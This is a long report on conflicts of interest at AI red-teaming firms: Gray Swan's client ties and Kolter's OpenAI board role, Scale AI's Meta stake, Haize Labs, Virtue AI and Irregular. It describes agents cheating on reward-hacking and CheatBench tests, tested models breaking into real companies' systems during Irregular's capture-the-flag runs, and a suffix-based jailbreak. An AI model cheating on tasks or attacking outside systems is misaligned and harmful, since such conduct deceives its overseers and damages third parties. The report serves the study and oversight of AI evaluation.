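Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Gray Swan in 2023. Forbes traces the idea to their discovery that year that adding a string of random characters to a request could get it past the safety filters of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Developers have since fixed the flaw. Less than a month after the firm's launch, OpenAI became its first client and used its technology to attack the o1 family of models.

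By May 2026, Gray Swan's clients also included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, according to Forbes. That month, Gray Swan (2026) announced the $40 million investment, led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. It said it had more than 20 customers and had been cited in 11 recent system cards. Forbes reported that the investment valued the firm at $200 million.

Forbes also reports that frontier developers provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, but doesn't say how much each pays. If the six developers on its list are the only ones among exactly 20 customers, they each provide more than 8 per cent of the revenue on average, and the other 14 customers each provide less than 4 per cent. On average, losing a developer would therefore cost Gray Swan more than twice as much as losing another customer. One developer could also pay far more than the average.

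Gray Swan sells protection as well as testing. Its products include an automated attacker, Shade, and a filter, Cygnal. It also offers to train safety into the model itself, a service aimed at developers that release their models for download. Attacks from the Arena help train Cygnal, so the testing business improves the protection business.

Snowflake, a data company, uses Gray Swan's software to test two of its own AI agents and has built Gray Swan's protection into the platform it sells to other companies. Its venture capital arm also invested in Gray Swan's May funding round. The Snowflake executive who praises Gray Swan in the funding announcement therefore represents a customer, a business partner and a part-owner.

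Gray Swan put the size of its red-teaming community at more than 15,000 in the May announcement and more than 23,000 in *Test Safety at Scale*. The community may have grown, but neither figure shows how many people attack a particular model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a more useful count for a competition held from November 16 to 27, 2026. Of the 4,508 people who took part, 1,179 (about 26 per cent) broke at least one model.

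### Kolter's two roles

Kolter is Gray Swan's chief scientist and has sat since 2024 on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In May 2026, Forbes described him as chair of the board's safety and security committee, which oversees major model launches. He therefore helps oversee launches of models that his firm may have tested for OpenAI.

Directors often recuse themselves from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. Kolter could do so whenever the committee considers Gray Swan's results or OpenAI considers hiring the firm. Forbes does not mention a recusal, and Gray Swan's funding announcement quotes him as chief scientist and co-founder without mentioning his position at OpenAI. OpenAI may still have a rule that covers the conflict.

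If Gray Swan reported a serious flaw just before a launch, Kolter would have to weigh evidence from his own company, which benefits if OpenAI remains a client. He might trust that evidence too readily because he knows the people who produced it. If he pressed for a delay that other directors thought unnecessary, they might wonder whether he was promoting his firm's work. None of this shows that he has handled any decision badly or that Gray Swan has softened a finding.

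OpenAI also has a good reason to want him on the committee. He has spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack, and a director without that background might not know when to doubt a reassuring test result. If OpenAI excluded everyone with business ties to AI testing, it would have fewer experts to choose from.

OpenAI's competitors also have reason to care, because they may give Gray Swan early access to models, and some of what its testers learn would interest OpenAI. Contracts can forbid Gray Swan from sharing that information, and the firm can keep Kolter off those companies' projects. Anthropic and Google were still clients two years after he joined OpenAI's board, which suggests they found the risk acceptable.

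### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of tests). The firm promises to pay for these evaluations itself, keep editorial control and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. If kept, these promises would stop a developer from paying for a particular score or vetoing it.

Gray Swan gets its money from customers and investors, and developers are its largest source of revenue. Even when no client pays for the tracker directly, the firm could not stay in business or keep the tracker running without clients.

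A conflict policy can help readers judge how much an evaluator depends on the companies it tests if the policy includes figures. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce, for example, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the developers themselves. Transluce also promises to disclose when a developer has paid for an evaluation, and requires the developer to do the same. As of the policy's last update, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations.

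A policy for Gray Swan would need to cover more conflicts. Readers would want to know how much of its revenue comes from each developer, which models it has both ranked and tested privately, and whether Kolter takes part in evaluating OpenAI's models.

One benchmark on the tracker measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to get a high score without doing the task properly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both clients, took the top seven places, according to iAfrica. The table shows some of these results alongside scores for indirect prompt injection, using figures from iAfrica and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Lower scores are better. The client list is the one Forbes published in May.

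| Test | Model | Developer's tie to Gray Swan | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Client | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Client | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | xAI's Grok 4.7 | Client | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | Client | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Client | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not on Forbes's list | 64.7% |
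| Prompt injection | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Helped develop 12 benchmarks | 94.3% |

Gray Swan's clients had some of the best and worst scores, and a partner had the worst prompt-injection score. This is hard to explain if Gray Swan favours everyone it does business with. It could still favour some clients over others, but the simplest explanation is that the models differ.

Results from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, partly support the reward-hacking ranking. In its CheatBench test, agents work on difficult tasks with an answer file hidden nearby, which the instructions do not explicitly forbid them to use. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of cheating, at 11 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Grok. Gray Swan also found that Opus 5.5 rarely cheated and that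 Grok and one of the Gemini models often did.

The two tests agree less about OpenAI. In September 2026, its Astra model had the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, at 48.2 per cent, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*. Gray Swan's figure of 0.8 per cent is for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The newer model may cheat much less, or Gray Swan's 25 scenarios may give models less incentive to cheat. Running both tests on the same model would help settle this.

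Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes its test hard for outsiders to repeat. The precaution is sensible, but Fakti.bg quotes Gray Swan's Nick Winter as saying that the AI community needs "credible evidence that can be verified and challenged". Gray Swan could let a government institute rerun a sample of the test without making the questions public.

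Private work could also affect public scores without anyone cheating. Developers can pay Gray Swan to test their models on its prompt-injection benchmarks and get full access to the results. They can then fix weaknesses before Gray Swan tests the released model for the tracker. A better score may mean that the model is safer, or that it has become good at resisting Gray Swan's style of attack.

Developers have some influence on the benchmarks too. Gray Swan made 12 of the 17 with Nvidia, and according to its changelog, it added a "Meta credit" to the reward-hacking benchmark on December 2. The credit could be for anything from data to design. Nvidia still scored poorly on prompt injection, so helping to develop benchmarks does not guarantee a good result.

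### Haize Labs and Virtue AI

Leonard Tang started Haize Labs in New York in 2024. Within two years, it had worked for Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Air Canada, Deloitte and Epic Games (Scott, 2026, *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability*). The firm tested and helped protect frontier models, sold large companies software for monitoring their AI systems, and ran a free programme for small businesses.

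On September 17, 2026, Beacon Software announced that it had bought Haize Labs, without disclosing the price. Beacon, a Toronto holding company, owns 45 software companies that serve customers such as campgrounds and construction firms. Dina (2026) reports in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that Haize's team became Beacon's research group and that Tang took charge of the AI system Beacon installs across its companies.

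Tang said that large corporations would have plenty of AI and that making it useful to the rest of the economy was the harder problem. Scott reports that Beacon was interested partly because Haize had worked with small businesses, such as family restaurants and immigration law firms. Neither explanation has much to do with finding flaws in frontier models.

Haize may have sold because testing for developers did not earn it enough to stay independent. Prominent clients do not guarantee a steady income if they hire a firm only before a launch and can do more of the work themselves. Or Beacon may have made a generous offer, or Tang may have wanted to do something else. Outsiders cannot tell whether the sale was a rescue or a success without the price or Haize's accounts. Either way, the people who had learned to test frontier models moved to work that was worth more to a buyer in another business.

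Beacon does not develop frontier models, so the sale creates no obvious conflict over Haize's earlier findings. A sale to a developer could create one. Dina's article links to a report that OpenAI had acquired Promptfoo, whose tests had shown GPT-5.2 becoming much easier to jailbreak over several turns. Owners who hope to sell their firm to a developer have a reason to stay on good terms with every possible buyer, including developers that aren't yet clients.

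Developers can also hire a firm's staff without buying the firm. In June 2026, Meta hired people from Virtue AI, an AI security start-up that had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the American standards agency NIST. By October 2, Meta was letting them go. A spokesperson said "the arrangement didn’t work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

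Meta's explanation gives no reason to think that the staff had reported something unwelcome. But they had moved to Meta from a firm that tested its rivals, and could have brought knowledge of weaknesses in those rivals' models. Confidentiality terms may prevent them from sharing details, but they would probably still remember which kinds of attack worked. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns of a related problem, that assessors may go easy on a company if they might later work there.

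Short-lived firms also make it harder for readers to judge a tester by its record. If a firm tests a model in 2025 and stops testing in 2026, it has no testing clients left to lose when someone finds a flaw in 2027.

### What a firm stands to lose

In its funding announcement, Gray Swan calls itself "Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab". Jake Flomenberg of Wing says in the same announcement that security teams at other companies now hold their own AI systems to the same standard. Developers' names therefore help Gray Swan win customers elsewhere. If a large developer publicly dropped the firm, Gray Swan would lose the fee and part of its sales pitch. Selling to more corporations makes Gray Swan less dependent on developers' money, but it still needs the developers' endorsement.

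The word "trusted" is also ambiguous. A developer might trust a firm because it keeps secrets and meets deadlines. Readers of a system card want to know whether the firm would insist on reporting a flaw that the developer preferred to play down, and the developer's trust doesn't prove that it would.

Citations carry a similar risk. Gray Swan promises developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A firm that wants citations has good reason to use careful methods, because critics will read the results. But developers choose what to cite, and if they prefer tests on which their models do well, the firm will be tempted to offer them.

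A firm that sells both tests and filters can have the opposite incentive, to make the danger look large, because an alarming report gives customers more reason to buy a filter. The tracker's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are generally easier to manipulate happens to help Gray Swan sell safety training to their developers. The finding may well be correct, since outside tests of a downloaded model may not include the filters that protect a commercial product. Kolter argues that companies running such a model on their own computers want it to be reasonably safe by default.

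On December 2, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for a version of Nvidia's model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name it has also used for models it hardened against attack. The label suggests Gray Swan was testing its own work. A low failure rate would be good publicity for the firm, so an outside check would be especially valuable.

Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning about selling other services to a company the firm examines. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and they say it ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen was a large firm with many other clients, so having many clients does not by itself protect an auditor's judgement.

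Anthropic has set a stricter condition for some of its outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. By then, Anthropic had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Whether Gray Swan would meet this condition depends on how much of its revenue comes from Anthropic alone, since a firm could earn nearly all its income from developers without depending heavily on any one of them.

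### Rivals, reputation and public scores

Gray Swan has many clients who compete with one another, which gives it some protection. If it graded OpenAI's models gently, Anthropic and Google would have reason to complain, and both employ people who could spot a suspicious score. Gray Swan also has bargaining power because several developers report results on its benchmarks, and a developer that stopped might have to explain why.

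Competition between clients discourages a testing firm from favouring one of them, but it is a weaker check on tests that are too easy for all of them. Every developer would benefit from a benchmark that made the whole industry look safer, and none would have a reason to complain. A reader who wants to know whether the tests are hard enough needs the opinion of someone who doesn't build models.

Reputation gives Gray Swan another reason to be strict. Its founders became known for breaking other people's safeguards, and repeatedly missing jailbreaks would damage their standing with researchers as well as customers. *Gray Swan*, the set of notes on Anthropic's testing, describes the firm's Agent Red Teaming benchmark as a joint project with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's involvement makes it harder for the firm to weaken that benchmark unnoticed, but it provides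 no such check on the firm's private reports.

The tracker is the best public evidence that Gray Swan is willing to embarrass the companies that pay it. It published cheating rates of 62.8 per cent for a Google model and 50.9 per cent for an xAI model, but both models were already on the market. A bad result in a private test before launch could harm a client more, because the client might have to delay the release, and the public would not normally see how firmly the testers had stated the result.

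NPR reports that outside evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest. It describes no case in which a firm softened a finding to please a developer, and neither do Forbes's account of Gray Swan or the reports on Haize Labs and Virtue AI. The closest documented example involves two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, which disclosed that they changed the tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after comments from OpenAI.

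The lack of a known case is weak evidence that testers never soften their findings. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and the company wrote its own summary of their main findings. If a tester lowered a severity rating in a private draft, the public would probably learn of it only if someone compared that draft with the final report and was free to say so.

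## Scale AI and the 2025 Meta investment

Meta owns 49 per cent of Scale AI, which ties Scale more closely to a developer than any testing contract would. Scale also seeks red-teaming work from frontier developers, including Meta's rivals. A rival that hires Scale must be willing to show an unreleased model to a company that Meta partly owns.

### Red-teaming in a data business

Scale has sold training data since its early years. A contractor might write a question and a good answer, or mark the better of two model answers, and a developer then trains its model on thousands of such examples. Scale's contractors began with simple labelling of text and images. The company later recruited people with doctorates and nursing degrees to help with more advanced models, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). Verdict reports that some labels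 cost up to $100 each.

Red-teaming calls for similar skills. A contractor who writes an attack and marks whether the model's answer was harmful produces both a test result and a labelled example that the developer can use to train the model to refuse. Scale AI's job notice *Strategic Projects Lead, Red Team* describes a team that produces such data for major developers, runs evaluations and publishes benchmarks. The team's subjects include jailbreaks, prompt injection, hacking, weapons and self-harm.

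Scale can sell a developer both a test and the data to fix the problems the test finds. *Scale AI*, an encyclopedia article on the company, describes software that looks for a model's weaknesses and flags where more training data would help. Like Gray Swan, which sells filters, Scale may gain when a test finds many problems.

Whoever takes the job will manage relations with developers, try to turn one-off projects into continuing ones, and help shape how Scale presents its public benchmarks. The same employee will therefore have a reason to keep developers happy and some influence over how Scale presents comparisons of their models to the public.

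### Public exercises and safety rankings

In August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, using a platform that Scale built. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models, so Scale was handling tests of rival products two years before Meta bought its stake in Scale.

That November, Scale opened its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL). The lab's aims included better red-teaming methods, according to Maginative's *Scale AI Launches New Safety Lab to Advance AI Evaluations*.

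In May 2024 Scale AI's SEAL lab began publishing model rankings. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) promises "neutrality and integrity" and describes the company as a third-party evaluator. Scale paid for the rankings itself and kept the test questions private. The first four rankings covered coding, mathematics, following instructions and languages other than English. They included 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*.

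Scale also ranked models on how well they resisted 1,000 human-written prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. It retired that ranking in January 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Adversarial Robustness*.

In February 2025 Scale announced that the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had authorised it as the first outside company to evaluate models on the institute's behalf. Scale and the institute would develop tests together. Developers could volunteer to have Scale run the tests, then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Four months later Meta, which develops its own AI models, owned almost half of Scale.

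Scale published its main safeguard test, FORTRESS, on June 18, 2025, within a week of the Meta deal. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) credits a group named only as "Scale Red Team" alongside the individual researchers. The test has about 1,010 prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, of which Scale has made 500 public. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response gives usable help. Three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer these questions by majority vote. A response's score is the percentage of questions answered yes, so two out of five gives 40 per cent. A model's risk score is its average over all the prompts.

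Two models with the same average risk score can behave differently. A score of 20 could mean that a model fully answered one request in five and refused the rest, or that it gave a fifth of the relevant detail every time. The first model would usually be more useful to a criminal.

Scale also measures how often a model refuses harmless questions on similar subjects, since a model could get the lowest possible risk score by refusing everything. Scale Labs' *Fortress* reports that DeepSeek's R1 had a risk score of 74.39 but refused only 0.49 per cent of the harmless questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 12.96 and refused 21.07 per cent.

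The public attacks in FORTRESS are single messages. In the 2024 study of human attackers, most of the successful jailbreaks by Scale's red-teamers took several turns, so a good FORTRESS score doesn't show that a model would resist someone who keeps trying.

### What Meta bought

Meta announced the deal on June 12, 2025. It paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake, which valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its earlier valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" unit but kept his seat on Scale's board. About ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

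Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) compares the deal to Microsoft's with Inflection AI and Google's with Character.AI. In each case, a large company hired a start-up's leaders without buying the whole start-up. Unlike the other two, Scale already worked for most of Meta's competitors.

Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reports that Meta intended to transfer the voting rights for its stake to Wang, which would give him control of Scale for the first time. Meta's stake is non-voting, which normally keeps an investor out of a company's decisions, but if the transfer happened, Meta's own head of AI can vote those shares. Newcomer relied on one unnamed person familiar with the terms, so Wang's control is not certain.

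By July 2026 Scale was calling Wang its chairman, and Estrada (2026), in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, describes him as both Scale's chair and Meta's chief AI officer. His conflict of interest is more direct than Zico Kolter's at Gray Swan, because Wang runs the development of Meta's models.

### How the customers responded

Google was Scale's largest customer, accounting for $150 million of its $870 million revenue in 2024, or about 17 per cent. Google had set aside $200 million for human-labelled data in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by Verdict. Within days of the announcement, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave and had begun talking to Scale's competitors. Its unnamed sources said Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also considering leaving. Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and xAI did not respond.

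OpenAI at first seemed likely to remain a Scale customer. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reported on June 16 that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had spoken at a conference in Paris the week before, just after the deal, about keeping Scale as one of many suppliers. "We don’t want to ice the ecosystem," she said. She thought companies would slow innovation if they shut one another out after every acquisition.

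On June 19, Metz reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was phasing out its work with Scale. A spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before Meta bought its stake. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had decided it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

Friar may have been describing the work that remained, while the spokesperson was describing where it was heading. Forbes had also reported that the wind-down had been going on for months, which supports OpenAI's account. If so, the Meta deal did not cause OpenAI to start leaving, though it may have removed any reason to stay.

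Droege tried to reassure the remaining customers on July 1. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), he said of Meta, "There’s no preferential access that they have to anything." He said Meta had been a customer since 2019 and Scale would support it like any other.

About two weeks later, Scale cut 200 employees, roughly 14 per cent of its staff, according to Gülen (2025) in *Scale AI cuts 14% after Meta poaches CEO*. A spokesperson told The Verge that Scale also cut 500 contractors around the world as part of a plan to streamline the data business.

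### What a rival could learn from a red team

Someone who labels data for a developer learns a little about its plans. A large order for chemistry problems, for instance, suggests that the developer wants its next model to be better at chemistry. Reuters reported that developers worried this kind of information could reach Meta through Scale.

A red team usually learns more, because it may test an unreleased model and it records which attacks succeed. A competitor that obtained those records would know how capable the model was and roughly when to expect its release. It could also train its own model to resist the same attacks, then advertise that its product withstands attacks that work on the other company's. Because many attacks work on several companies' models, the records would be valuable even to a competitor that had no wish to publicize another model's failures.

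Poor red-teaming is also harder to detect than poor labelling. Scale tests its evaluators with tasks whose answers it already knows, and a customer can check a sample of labelled data in the same way. No one has a complete list of a new model's flaws, so a rival of Meta might not notice if a red team put less effort into the rival's model than into Meta's.

Meta has a financial reason to leave Scale's client files alone, because its stake in Scale would lose value if developers believed that Scale passed on their secrets. Scale's contracts can also forbid such disclosure. However, Meta has much more to gain or lose from its own models. The headline of *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) puts Meta's bet on AI at more than $100 billion, so a lead over OpenAI could be worth more to Meta than all of Scale.

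Droege's assurance covers Meta's access as a customer but not what Wang may see as chairman. Boards often discuss their company's largest contracts, and Meta could infer a rival's expected launch date from the date of a planned engagement alone. Scale could keep Wang out of any discussion of Meta's competitors and let a client's auditor check that the separation works.

No report shows that Meta received another developer's test results, or that Scale tested a rival's model less thoroughly because of the deal. The reported departures also do not show that developers stopped trusting Scale's red team, because OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned only data and Google's reported spending was for labelling. A developer could stop buying data from Scale and still hire its red team, although it would be odd to trust Scale with information about a model's weaknesses but not with the model's training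 examples.

In the job notice, Scale says its red team still works with "major model developers". The notice is undated but probably from 2026, because it lists the Mayo Clinic as a partner and Scale described the clinic as a recent customer in July 2026. It does not name the red team's clients, and it mentions Meta only among the "industry leaders" that Scale as a whole works with. Developers often leave their testers unnamed in system cards, so outsiders can't easily tell which of Meta's rivals, if any, still use Scale for red-teaming.

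### Contractors and exposed documents

In January 2025 a group of Scale's contractors sued the company in a federal court in California. They alleged that they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and child abuse without adequate psychological support, and that they suffered post-traumatic stress and other harm as a result. TechCrunch reported that it was the third lawsuit by Scale's workers in little more than a month, after two over pay and employment status. Scale replied that contractors receive advance notice of sensitive material, can opt out at any time and have access to wellness programmes.

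These are allegations, not court findings. The opt-out would be a strong answer to them if contractors could move to other work at the same pay, but many would probably stay on a project if leaving meant waiting without income for another.

Briefly's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reports that contractors have also complained of pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding sessions and less work since the Meta deal, and that some have left. This matters to red-teaming clients because a firm that loses a few of its best attackers may test much less effectively, even if its headcount barely changes.

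In June 2025, the month of the deal, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept confidential material from projects for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Some of the documents exposed contractors' personal details. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

The lapse concerned ordinary data projects, but it shows that a promise not to favour Meta offers little protection if strangers can open a client's files. If those files held working jailbreaks, the damage could also spread well beyond the client.

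### Scale under Francis deSouza

Scale now presents itself mainly as a company that builds AI applications for businesses and governments. Droege had moved investment away from labelling before Scale AI (2026) announced that Francis deSouza would take over as chief executive on August 10. DeSouza had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and president of its security products. Google was reportedly the largest customer to leave Scale.

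Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) describes the appointment as a sign that Scale sees itself as an enterprise AI company, not a data firm. The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO* reports that the applications business is on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. Scale has also expanded a Pentagon agreement to $500 million and hired hundreds of contractors to produce training data for robotics companies by controlling robotic arms.

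Scale survived the loss of customers but grew less than investors had hoped. The company told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million in 2024. Newcomer reports that before the deal, people had expected about $2 billion. The total doesn't show how much came from Meta, which had promised to deepen its work with Scale.

In December 2026, Estrada listed EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of War among Scale's customers. DeSouza said in a statement that Scale was also deepening its work with the leading AI labs, without naming them. If applications become its main source of income, Scale will depend less on developers' fees but have less commercial reason to keep a strong red team for frontier models.

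Scale's research has moved in the same direction. In March 2026 it expanded SEAL into Scale Labs, whose subjects include AI agents, business software and oversight. Liu (2026) says in *Introducing Scale Labs* that Scale is adapting FORTRESS for governments. But the six most recent papers Scale Labs listed, from June to September 2026, dealt with subjects such as coding, medical records and business agents, and none was about safeguards against misuse.

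### Ranking its part-owner's models

Scale still publishes test results for Meta's models and ranks them against rivals' models. The table gives results for Meta's Muse family, the first models from the unit that Wang leads. All but the FORTRESS result come from Scale Labs' leaderboards page in late 2026.

| Scale's test | Subject | Meta model | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistressBench | Support for people in crisis | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1st | 88.39 |
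| Professional Reasoning, Legal | Legal practice | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1st | 61.56 |
| Professional Reasoning, Finance | Finance | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1st | 59.54 |
| HiL-Bench | Asking for missing information | Muse Wonder 1.0 | 1st | 79.67 |
| MCP Atlas | Using software tools | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1st | 88.10 |
| MultiChallenge | Varied, interdisciplinary tasks | Muse Spark | 3rd | 75.52 |
| FORTRESS | Safeguards | Muse Spark | Joint 22nd | 20.22 (lower is better) |

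Meta's models lead at least five of Scale's 19 rankings, and they take all three top places in crisis support, law and finance. Their lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on MCP Atlas is less than one point, within the margin of error. On HiL-Bench, they lead GPT-6 Astra, the best model from another company, by more than 14 points.

Favouritism is one possible explanation, but Meta's weaker results count against it. No Meta model appears in the top three of any of Scale's five software-engineering rankings. On FORTRESS, a safeguard test where Scale could also have favoured Meta, Muse Spark's risk score was about two and a half times that of the best model, though it was half that of Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick.

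Meta's models may also do well because Meta buys training data from Scale. If the same company recruits the experts who write the training examples and those who write the tests, a model may learn to answer in a style that scores well on the tests, even if it never sees a test question. Scale's other data customers could gain the same advantage. Outsiders could check for this effect by giving the models legal and financial tests written by a company that does not supply Meta.

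Scale has rules against more direct forms of cheating. It says a model may appear in a ranking only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, because the developer could otherwise save them and train on them. Yet several rankings include successive models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Scale may have used new prompts or kept the old ones out of developers' records. It may also have made exceptions, which its 2024 rules allowed if it greyed out the model and noted the risk.

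Scale added another rule when it launched a ranking based on users' preferences in September 2025. Gu (2025) promises in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that Scale will not sell or share similar data from the previous 60 days, so that developers cannot tune their models to the current ranking. The rule covers Meta as a buyer of data, along with every other customer, but not what a part-owner might learn through the board.

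Gu does not mention Meta's stake, although the announcement came three months after the deal. The main leaderboards page and the FORTRESS page do not mention it either. When Scale announced deSouza's appointment, it quoted Wang as founder and chairman without adding that he works for Meta. Newspapers covered the stake widely, but a hospital manager comparing models for crisis support may never have read about it.

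A short notice beside each Meta result would be enough to inform such readers of Meta's stake in Scale. Scale could also ask an outside body to rerun the tests on which Meta's models rank first. In 2024, before Meta's 2025 investment, Scale said it planned to have "trusted third party organizations" help review its rankings.

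## Irregular and the tests that reached real companies

When rival developers hire the same testing firm, a mistake by that firm can affect all of them. In 2026, a fault in tests run by Irregular let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google break into the computers of real organisations that had no part in the tests and had not given the consent that red-teaming requires.

Dan Lahav, who had researched AI at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who had worked at Google, founded Irregular in Tel Aviv in 2023. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that the firm raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. It has about 45 employees according to The Indian Express, or about 35 according to the data company PitchBook.

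Developers have few alternatives to Irregular. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the start-up Von, named only METR and Apollo Research as having similar expertise, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*.

### What a capture-the-flag test measures

In a capture-the-flag test, the tester hides secret data, called the flag, on a computer in a simulated network. The model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. Irregular sometimes sets a model an impossible task and scores the techniques it tries.

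These tests measure how well a model can hack, not whether its safeguards would stop a customer from using it to hack. To measure skill, testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests, which also removes a layer of protection if the test goes wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's generally available models would have blocked what its models did in Irregular's tests. With the filters off, safety depended heavily on keeping the test machines disconnected from the internet.

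Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm runs at least thousands of simulations before a launch, usually within 48 to 72 hours. One of its tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data in a medium-sized company's database. That test led several developers' models to a real company.

### How the tests reached the internet

The developers' models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular's test machines were online. Irregular had also invented a company whose name matched a real internet domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but a few models found the real company and attacked it using basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords.

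The companies describe the cause differently. OpenAI (2026) attributes it to a misconfiguration of the test environment. Anthropic also cites a misconfiguration, along with "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". An unnamed source in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) says that developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for tests that typically have internet access. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but argues that some tests need a connection to be realistic.

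The difference affects who is to blame. If Irregular's staff left open a connection that they had agreed to close, the mistake was mainly Irregular's. If a developer told its model it had "no internet access" in a test that Irregular normally ran online, neither company had checked what the other was doing.

### What each developer reported

Anthropic has published by far the most detail. The table combines the developers' own statements with press reports.

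| Developer | Reported incidents | Number of runs | When they happened | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four | Seven | From January 2026 | Its own review |
| OpenAI | One real website exploited | Not stated | Not stated | Irregular told it on July 29 |
| Meta | One outside organisation breached | Not stated | Not stated | Irregular told it |
| Google | Three companies breached | At least three | May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July |

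Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The incident Anthropic considered most serious exposed several hundred rows of a real company's data.

That review missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further cases of similar severity.

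An outside review is valuable because Anthropic relied on its own model to check its models' behaviour. METR agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings by December 2026.

Bad runs were rare, which helps explain why nobody noticed them for months. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after a test. A random 1 per cent sample of its 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six bad runs, and a 10 per cent sample would have had about a 47 per cent chance.

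Even if only one run in 10,000 leads to an incident, a campaign of 5,000 independent runs has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one.

### Seven weeks of disclosures

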